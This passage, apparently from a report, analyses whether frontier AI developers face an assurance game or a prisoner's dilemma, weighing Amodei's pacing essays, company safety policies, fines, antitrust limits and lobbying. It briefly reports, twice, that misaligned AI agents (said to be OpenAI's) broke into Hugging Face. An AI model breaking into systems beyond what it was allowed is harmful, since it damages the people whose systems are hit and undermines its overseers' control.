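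More than 1,100 people signed the statement on the first day, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these low shares don't mean that everyone else disagreed. Altman said that OpenAI itself had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

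Axios calls the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game just as well. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would keep racing after the others had slowed down, and Axios gives no evidence of that.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the 70 signatory comments that were public by the end of the first day, and some do bear on which game developers are playing. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the companies see that the others also want to slow down. That is true of an assurance game but not of a prisoner's dilemma. Chang Sun of OpenAI likewise worried about companies and countries rushing "out of fear of what other actors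 will do".

Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, described something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that, by default, it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off otherwise. Dylan Moore, a third OpenAI employee, wanted any slowdown to be enforceable, so that those who stayed out could not gain an advantage. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does", which could describe either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

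These employees know their companies better than outsiders do, but even colleagues at OpenAI give different reasons for the race. Most don't decide how fast their company develops AI, and they may not know what it would do if its competitors stopped.

### Amodei's essay and the responses

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps:

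1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the access of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators whatever its competitors did. The steps that would limit the pace itself depend on other companies and governments.

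Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment work. Much of the danger he sees therefore depends on speed, which was unclear from his refusal to give a single probability. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer who slowed down alone would lose some.

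So Amodei prefers restraint by all to racing by all, and racing by all to being the only one to restrain. The essay doesn't show how he would rank racing while others restrain themselves. If all its competitors slowed down, Anthropic could keep part of its lead, take somewhat more care and still go faster than they did. We would need to know whether he would find that too dangerous, or merely unfair, to tell whether this is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

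Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. He later added that safety measures have significant costs but that pacing would be well worth them. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* also reports that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Of all the responses, this comes closest to accepting a disadvantage regardless of what competitors do, but a company can address safety in many ways without falling behind them.

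Musk endorsed Amodei's call with the words "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wants to slow down. And if Musk expects everyone's research to continue at full speed, he has a reason to race whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. His endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what xAI would do if its competitors stopped.

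Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments with the most influence over the race did not express support. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

### What the dissenters object to

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. His objection was to who would set the limits, so his reply is little evidence of how Cohere weighs the danger. A smaller company has an obvious interest in keeping larger competitors from deciding how fast it may grow.

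Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is more of a problem for the assurance-game argument. In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry had no need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Perhaps he thinks each company will delay a dangerous model out of self-interest, in which case Meta doesn't need reassurance about the others. Or he may think the remaining danger is too small to justify a general slowdown, and so prefer that every company race rather than that every company hold back. In either case, fear that others won't hold back would not be Meta's only reason for racing.

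Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk had both signed the July letter, so even very senior employees' signatures are a poor guide to what the head of a company wants.

### Slowing down is not stopping

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. In the meantime, Anthropic had gone public and delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants a slowdown but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely.

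If everyone stopped, the worry about authoritarian states would disappear, but the other two reasons would still apply. Amodei, like Musk with his stop button, may therefore prefer that everyone race rather than that everyone stop permanently. Neither game would then describe his view of a stop, even if one describes his view of a slowdown.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would like him to settle this by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would say no. A "no" would rule out both games for a complete stop. A "yes" would reveal less, because Amodei could still want to carry on alone once the others had paused.

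In the November essay, Amodei also writes more about his trust in Anthropic's own methods than he did in earlier statements. He writes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and argues that very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The more confident Amodei is that a year or two of careful work will be enough, the less danger he should see in Anthropic continuing carefully on its own, and the higher T becomes.

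Amodei also argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to adopt safer practices, and that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Still, a company that believes its lead makes everyone safer has a reason to keep it even when its competitors hold back.

However, he also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". He attaches no condition about competitors, so at that level of danger restraint would be Anthropic's dominant strategy, and it would not need reassurance that others would stop too. The promise is hard to test because only Anthropic can decide when it has come to believe that safe AI is impossible.

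In the essay, Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, but he wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. The gap makes sense for a company that would lose a lot by waiting 60 days alone and much less if every developer waited. But this would be true in both games, and the essay doesn't reveal whether Anthropic would wait 60 days if its competitors did so voluntarily.

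### Conditions written into company policies

Developers' safety policies, which set out the safeguards a model needs before the company goes further, also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

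In these clauses, each company reserves the right to do less if its competitors do less, which expresses P > S. An assurance game also requires R > T, and a clause expressing that would commit a company to do *more* once its competitors did. Google DeepMind leans toward such a commitment in its wording but does not make one.

Anthropic's condition is different. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Restraint then depends on how far behind competitors are, regardless of what they are doing. A leader with months to spare loses little by pausing alone, so it doesn't need to trust anyone. A company that is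 level with its competitors would risk more by pausing alone, and the condition doesn't commit it to pause even if they all do.

Anthropic came closer to making that promise in June 2026, when the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that build their successors. According to Felstead (2026), the institute welcomed the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development and linked it to systems for verifying what other developers were doing. He warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says the offer applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

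That criticism is partly right. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer that kept such a pledge would get 4 points for mutual restraint instead of 5 for racing alone. If it thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that all its competitors will ever slow down verifiably, it expects to lose 0.05 points on average by making the pledge, or nothing if it intends to break its word. A developer that wanted to race could therefore make the pledge to help its reputation. The pledge becomes informative as the condition gets closer to being met, because the developer will then have to act on it or find an excuse.

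### How much a call for a slowdown proves

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer is in an assurance game and that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The developer's head then calls for a general slowdown. The observer estimates the probability of such a call at 0.8 in an assurance game and 0.6 in a prisoner's dilemma. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, the chance that it is an assurance game becomes

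(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

The call is only a third more likely in one game than in the other, so it raises the observer's estimate from 50 to 57 percent. The wary developer at the end of the previous section needed evidence 18 times as likely in one game as in the other.

Nobody has measured the 0.8 or the 0.6, and the second number could be larger than the first. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma does best when the others slow down and it doesn't, so it has an extra reason to persuade them to slow down. If the two numbers were swapped, the same call would lower the probability of an assurance game to 43 percent.

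Several calls are not much better evidence than one. Altman's words are evidence about OpenAI and Musk's about xAI, so neither is much evidence about Anthropic. A second essay by Amodei adds little to the first, since someone who has called for a slowdown once will probably do so again. If the heads of four developers make one call each, and the observer treats the developers as independent, the chance that all four are in an assurance game rises from 6 to 11 percent. The chance for all four matters because one developer that is not in an assurance game may be enough to keep the rest racing.

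The calls are better evidence against the possibility that the developer prefers everyone racing to everyone holding back. Suppose the observer gives this possibility a 20 percent chance and each of the two games a 40 percent chance, and thinks such a developer would have only a 20 percent chance of calling for a slowdown.

| What the developer faces or wants | Before | After a call | If no call comes |
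|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 40% | 53% | 20% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Prefers racing by all | 20% | 7% | 40% |

A leader's call for a slowdown cuts the probability that the developer is content with the race from 20 to 7 percent. Without a call, the probability of an assurance game falls by half. The probability of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't change either way. With these numbers, a refusal to join the call is stronger evidence against an assurance game than a call is for one, so Zuckerberg's position is harder to discount than his competitors' agreement with each other.

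### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

The calculation assumes that leaders speak because of what they think about the race. They also have other reasons, most of which apply equally in both games, and this brings the two probabilities closer together.

Reputation is one reason a leader might call for a slowdown. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. A call for caution can therefore help a company hire, whether or not the company would exploit a competitor's restraint.

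Established companies may also want to protect their position. TheWrap cites critics who say Amodei's proposals would secure Anthropic's place and hold back smaller competitors, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. If everyone slows down, the leading companies are likely to keep their lead. This motive points towards a prisoner's dilemma like that of a cartel, in which all the firms want output to stay low but each gains by quietly selling more than its share.

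Anthropic's share offering is another reason for suspicion. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the September essay. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, and the second essay appeared eleven days later. Anthropic's shares rose that morning, but a large index provider was adding them to its indexes the same day, so Tech Trenches concedes that the essay can't be credited with the rise. OpenAI's timing is less suspicious because it put off its own listing this year while it continued its safety work.

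A company might also call for rules in the hope of reducing its legal liability. But Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with new safety laws, which is evidence against this motive in his case.

The best reply to the cynics is that some of these statements were risky to make. Altman and Amodei contradicted a president whose goodwill is valuable to them. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of the July letter withheld their names. Some employees evidently thought signing openly was risky, and the other 867 accepted that risk. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately", which is the opposite of what you would expect if the fear were only marketing.

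In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches. This warning is also hard to dismiss, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The company had no reason to publicize this risk, so it probably believes that restraint puts it at a disadvantage when others don't join in.

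Leaders who call for a slowdown despite these consequences are more likely to mean what they say. But a sincere developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also believe that the danger is serious, want everyone to slow down, and expect slowing down alone to hurt it. Making such a call would help show which game developers are in only if it hurt a developer that would race against restrained competitors more than one that would hold back too, and annoying the president hurts both about equally.

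### Evidence that would separate the games

A leader could make a more informative promise than any so far by committing to slow down by a stated amount, within a stated time, once named competitors had verifiably done so. The promise would be more convincing if the company had to pay a large penalty for breaking it. The penalty would cost nothing to a developer that wanted to match its competitors' restraint anyway, but it would deter one that hoped to keep racing while the others slowed down.

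A developer's conduct would be stronger evidence than any promise. Suppose a developer knows that all its main competitors have slowed down. Suppose also that an observer thinks the developer would hold back with a probability of 0.7 in an assurance game and 0.1 in a prisoner's dilemma, and considers the two games equally likely. Seeing the developer hold back would raise the observer's probability of an assurance game from 50 to 88 percent, while seeing it race would lower it to 25 percent.

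The autumn of 2026 offered a poor version of this test. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's second essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its training delay during those weeks. Critics could conclude that Google saw a competitor slow down and carried on.

But Google must have started work on those models well before it could have read the prospectus. Outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's delay, and a delay by one company didn't mean the others had slowed down. In an assurance game with several players, Google could still have had good reason to race. A fairer test would be whether Google started its next large training run later than planned after several competitors had verifiably postponed theirs.

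Researchers could use private documents to answer the question without waiting for such an event. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to disclose internal messages and plans, which executives wrote with less thought for their public image. A plan for responding to a competitor's pause would be far more useful than an expression of fear, which would add little to what leaders already say openly. If the company planned to use the time to win the competitor's customers or extend a lead, it would probably race while the competitor held back. If it planned to pause too, that would be rare direct evidence of R > T.

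Even then, the litigants choose which documents to use, and they usually look for damaging ones. The person who writes a plan may not be the one who decides. Executives may also never have considered that everyone else might stop, just as the British officers who wrote about railways in 1903 left out the case in which neither side built any.

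## Why lobbying for binding rules fits poorly with a pure assurance game

Some developers have called for laws that would bind them, as well as for a slowdown. On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), urged Congress to impose mandatory safety requirements on the most capable AI. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

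Developers in a pure assurance game would have little reason to lobby for binding rules. Suppose every developer prefers to hold back if the others do, and they all know this about one another. If each announces that it will hold back, the others have good reason to believe it, because a developer that expects restraint from the rest does best by keeping its word. A penalty for racing would add nothing, since nobody would want to race.

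A developer that asks for penalties anyway must think it isn't in a pure assurance game, in which every player prefers restraint if the others hold back and knows that the others do too. Perhaps it would be tempted to race while the others held back, or suspects that they would be tempted. Such temptation would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Or perhaps everyone prefers mutual restraint but the developer isn't sure of that, in which case the game could still be an assurance game, though not a pure one.

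### What a fine changes

Suppose a government fines every developer that races an amount *f*, which lowers T and P by *f*. In the running examples, T is 5 in the dilemma and 3 in the assurance game. With those payoffs, restraint is the best reply to restraint when 4 > T − *f*, and the best reply to racing when 0 > 2 − *f*.

A fine above 2 therefore makes restraint dominant in both the dilemma and the assurance game. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and any fine below 2 lowers the trust threshold in the original assurance game.

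| Fine | Starting from the dilemma (T = 5) | Starting from the assurance game (T = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, threshold 67% |
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, threshold 50% |
| 1.5 | Assurance game, threshold 50% | Assurance game, threshold 17% |
| 2.5 | Restraint is dominant | Restraint is dominant |

These are expected fines, so if regulators would catch a racing developer only one time in four, they would have to set the fine at 8 to deter it as much as a certain fine of 2.

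Even a developer that isn't tempted to race can gain from the fine. If it is 90 percent confident that its rival will restrain, it expects 3.6 from restraint without a fine. With a fine above 2, the rival is sure to restrain, so the developer gets 4, a gain of 0.4, and never pays the fine because it never races. A developer that is only 60 percent confident would race without the fine and expect 2.6, so it gains 1.4. A developer that is certain its rival will race gains 2.

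Two developers in the dilemma also get 2 each without a fine and 4 each with a fine above 2, so they gain as much from the rule as two untempted developers who would otherwise race. Lobbying for penalties is therefore evidence against a pure assurance game, but it doesn't show whether the reason is temptation or doubt.

A developer's attitude to exemptions would reveal more. If the fine applied only to its rival, a tempted developer would race and get 5 instead of 4. An untempted one would still show restraint, because it would get only 3 by racing. A company that asks for a strong rule and then tries to weaken it for itself is acting as if it were tempted.

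### A law can tell developers what to expect

A law on AI development could work much like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which drivers follow mainly because everyone else does and little because of the fine. Each developer would know that the others had read the law too, and such public information can make restraint possible where private estimates would lead to a race. The law could also define restraint. Developers that all want a slowdown may have quite different lengths in mind, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress.

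This explanation keeps the payoffs of an assurance game and drops only the assumption that developers know what to expect of each other. It would explain why a developer might want a law with small penalties, or even none. But the laws that developers have endorsed so far mostly concern what a company must publish and who may audit it, and a competitor's incident reports don't show when it will start its next training run.

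A law is also a poor signal while its future is in doubt. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the president ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's original Act didn't address the pace of AI development, but a state law that limited the pace could be challenged and replaced in the same way, so developers would be unwise to count on it.

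### Committed racers and newcomers

Penalties make more sense as protection against a rival that doesn't want restraint at all. In the example from Baliga and Sjöström's model, 1 percent of rivals were committed racers, with costs below 0.08, and fear of them was enough to make everyone race. A fine of just 0.1 would raise the cost of racing enough to leave no committed racers. With no committed racers to fear, restraint by everyone would be an equilibrium, although racing by everyone would still be one too.

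A fine above 2 would make restraint by everyone the only equilibrium. The most reluctant players would lose more than 10 by racing and only 10 by being left behind, so they would hold back whatever they expected others to do. Their restraint would make the next most reluctant players slightly less afraid of being left behind. The same reasoning that led everyone to race would now lead everyone to hold back.

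In this model, nearly all players have reason to lobby for a penalty aimed at very few of them. This explains the demand for binding rules better than the need for a public signal does. But it also means accepting that some players are not in an assurance game and that reassurance would not stop them from racing.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer is a committed racer. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg thinks every developer already has the incentive to go only as fast as is safe, and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits when any developer races, said that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". Neither man said that he would race regardless of what others did, but a developer that heard them might well prefer a binding law to other developers' promises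 of restraint.

A law could also cover companies that don't exist yet. If today's leaders agreed among themselves to slow down, a newcomer could overtake them without breaking any promise, whereas a statute can cover every developer that reaches a certain size. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). However, an American statute can't easily bind a developer in China. Lehane expects models from around the world to come closer to the frontier, and OpenAI wants compatible international standards partly for that reason.

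### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Developers may also seek binding rules because making their own agreement is legally risky. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or innovation. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

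Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). They argue that the rival executives made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposal, and that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

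In an assurance game, once a developer expects the others to show restraint, it can do the same by its own decision alone. The lawsuit threatens the earlier step, in which developers tell each other what they intend to do, because that step could become expensive if the courts accept the plaintiffs' argument. Suppose developers that slow down after exchanging such statements each face an expected legal cost of 1.5 under antitrust law. In the running assurance game, R then falls from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 from racing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

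The size of this legal risk is unclear. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens much safety work to sharing technical information about cyber threats, which the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could usually do. It places discussions of training investment, release dates or the pace of innovation closer to agreements that the law forbids. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department can say in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

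In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether developers needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Another thought the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and so preferred regulation to an agreement among them. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

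The antitrust explanation requires the least change to the pure assurance game. Developers could have the preferences the game assumes, and know that they share them, yet still need help because the law keeps them from planning together. That would give them a reason to ask for permission to coordinate, but not for penalties. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies did approach Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

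OpenAI's position fits this explanation badly. It wants binding rules, but Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A statute that required every developer to slow down would also remove the need for an agreement about pace, but by OpenAI's own account, none of the state bills it has endorsed would require this.

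### What developers have asked for

The provisions a developer wants in a law are better evidence of whether it faces an assurance game than the fact that it wants a law. A developer that only doubts its rivals needs to know what they are doing, while one that fears that it or a rival will be tempted to race needs a rule that makes racing less attractive.

| What the rules would do | Examples | What it changes |
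|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure and audits | State safety laws, the FRONTIER Act | Doubt about what others are doing |
| Limit the pace of development | Amodei's waiting period, OpenAI's shared standards for slowing or stopping | The temptation to race |
| Override stricter state laws | OpenAI's June agenda, a House draft with a three-year freeze | Neither |

Nearly all the detailed legislation OpenAI supports is about disclosure and audits. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It described them as requiring public reports on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, protecting whistleblowers and holding developers accountable. In September it added California's SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. Two other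 Californian bills it endorsed the same day, on chatbots for children and on screening orders for synthetic genes, have little to do with a race between developers.

OpenAI gave up very little by making these endorsements. SB 813 and AB 1405 had already passed the legislature when OpenAI announced its support, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that California's governor signed both on the same day. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the bills it endorsed that September, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. It attributed its change of mind to the recent jump in what AI can do. That explanation may be sincere, but a company that expected the bills to become law anyway would also have had good reason to endorse them.

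Developers in an assurance game would want disclosure if their main problem were doubt about their rivals. Some other proposals have the same purpose. For example, Musk suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models, because they "have an incentive to keep the others honest". But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can also support disclosure, since publishing a report on its risks doesn't stop it from racing. Support for disclosure laws is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would match its rivals' restraint.

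Limits on pace would be more informative, but the requests for them are less developed. Lehane wants governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", but doesn't propose where to set them. Amodei's waiting period is the most specific proposal from a developer. His September essay also called for an international "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

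If he is right about that, developers would gain little by racing while others keep to the limit, so a modest penalty would be enough to create an assurance game. If the temptation in the dilemma were 0.2 instead of 1, a fine just above 0.2 would be sufficient. Making restraint dominant would still take a fine above 2, because a smaller temptation doesn't reduce the loss from being left behind.

### Money on both sides

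Some people who run or fund AI companies have also spent heavily on elections, on opposing sides. Anthropic and Amodei helped fund Public First, which spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections in support of stricter regulation. Leading the Future, which favors lighter federal rules, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among Leading the Future's backers.

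Their biggest clash was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June, the same month OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supported. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year, but he dropped plans to give the same amount again after many OpenAI employees objected.

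Brockman's donation was his own, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted Bores to lose. But a competitor judging OpenAI's intentions would see the company endorse a law while its president paid for a campaign against the law's author. Public First's spending is better evidence that its donors want rules, because it matches their public statements. The spending doesn't show whether Anthropic is tempted to defect, since an effective rule is worth as much to a tempted developer caught in a race as to an untempted one.

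The election also changed which rules developers are likely to get. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, was rewriting the bill. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

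The provision on self-improvement would address the doubts that matter most for a race, because a developer that could see how far its rivals had automated their research would know much more about their pace than it could learn from incident reports. The outline still contains no known limit on that pace. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed stronger powers that would let the government halt the *deployment* of models that pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could still train such a model and use it internally, unless the law defined deployment broadly.

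### Overriding stricter laws

Developers and their trade groups have also asked for pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June, OpenAI said it would support pre-empting state rules on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework existed. That month, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They feared that companies would use the freeze to get state protections struck down in court.

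Pre-emption on its own doesn't reassure anyone or reduce the temptation to race, and it can make racing more tempting. Suppose a state imposes a penalty of 1.5 on racing, which turns the dilemma in the running example into an assurance game. If a federal law replaced it with a penalty of 0.5, the developers would be back in the dilemma. A stricter state law that applied to all the leading developers wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, so a developer that wanted general restraint would have little reason to remove it.

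The industry's case for pre-emption is mainly about cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states and that conflicting rules are especially hard on smaller businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument and the reply of Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". CCIA's own economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Whether or not that estimate is right, a developer that wanted a slowdown would not seek faster adoption.

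A single standard could help developers coordinate if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state rules they replaced. OpenAI's support depends on the framework being comprehensive, and by September it was calling on states to keep acting until Congress did. It also wrote that making the rules consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place". So its position is compatible with wanting strong rules, but only if the federal framework turns out to be strong.

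The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. A developer that wants every competitor to show restraint should prefer the outline's approach, while one that mainly wants cheaper compliance should prefer the original.

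### Protection for incumbents

A more cynical explanation is that the leading developers want rules to keep competitors out. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion will hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $30 million may not survive. The leaders would then benefit from regulation even if they did not fear catastrophe.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal view, companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Gomez of Cohere agrees, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and other smaller firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

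Lehane replies that frontier rules should apply only to the handful of well-funded companies with the most capable systems, and not to start-ups. The bills largely follow this principle. The FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a bill that Fiefia proposed in Utah reserved the heaviest duties for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. Such rules raise costs for the leaders and spare small companies. But a challenger would cross the threshold just as it became a serious threat, so the exemption mostly helps companies that stay behind. A limit on pace could protect the leaders even more, because challengers would find it hard to overtake them while obeying it.

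OpenAI's history counts against the cynical reading, because the company had little reason to resist disclosure laws for as long as it did if they were a good way to keep out competitors. It changed its position after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its models had become much more capable, which is consistent with it having become more worried. But the political climate had also changed, so OpenAI may just have wanted a say in rules it could no longer prevent.

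Meta's opposition only partly fits the cynical reading. Meta can afford compliance more easily than almost any start-up, so it should welcome costly paperwork that keeps small firms out. But Zuckerberg has opposed a coordinated slowdown, which would be less welcome to a rich company that wanted to overtake the leaders. Protecting incumbents is therefore a more plausible motive for seeking limits on pace than for seeking disclosure rules with high thresholds. This weakens the best evidence lobbying could provide, because a leading developer might ask for limits on pace out of fear of catastrophe, distrust of its rivals or a wish to stay ahead.

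## When promises and costly signals can reassure

A developer that wants to end the race has to convince its rivals that it will hold back if they do. It could promise to, which economists call *cheap talk* because the developer gives up nothing by making the promise and isn't bound by it. Or it could send a *costly signal*, an act that a developer planning to race would lose too much by imitating.

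### A promise that any developer would make

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that cheap talk should achieve nothing in a stag hunt. In this report's assurance game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races. It will therefore promise restraint to get its rival to restrain. A developer that intends to restrain makes the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it.

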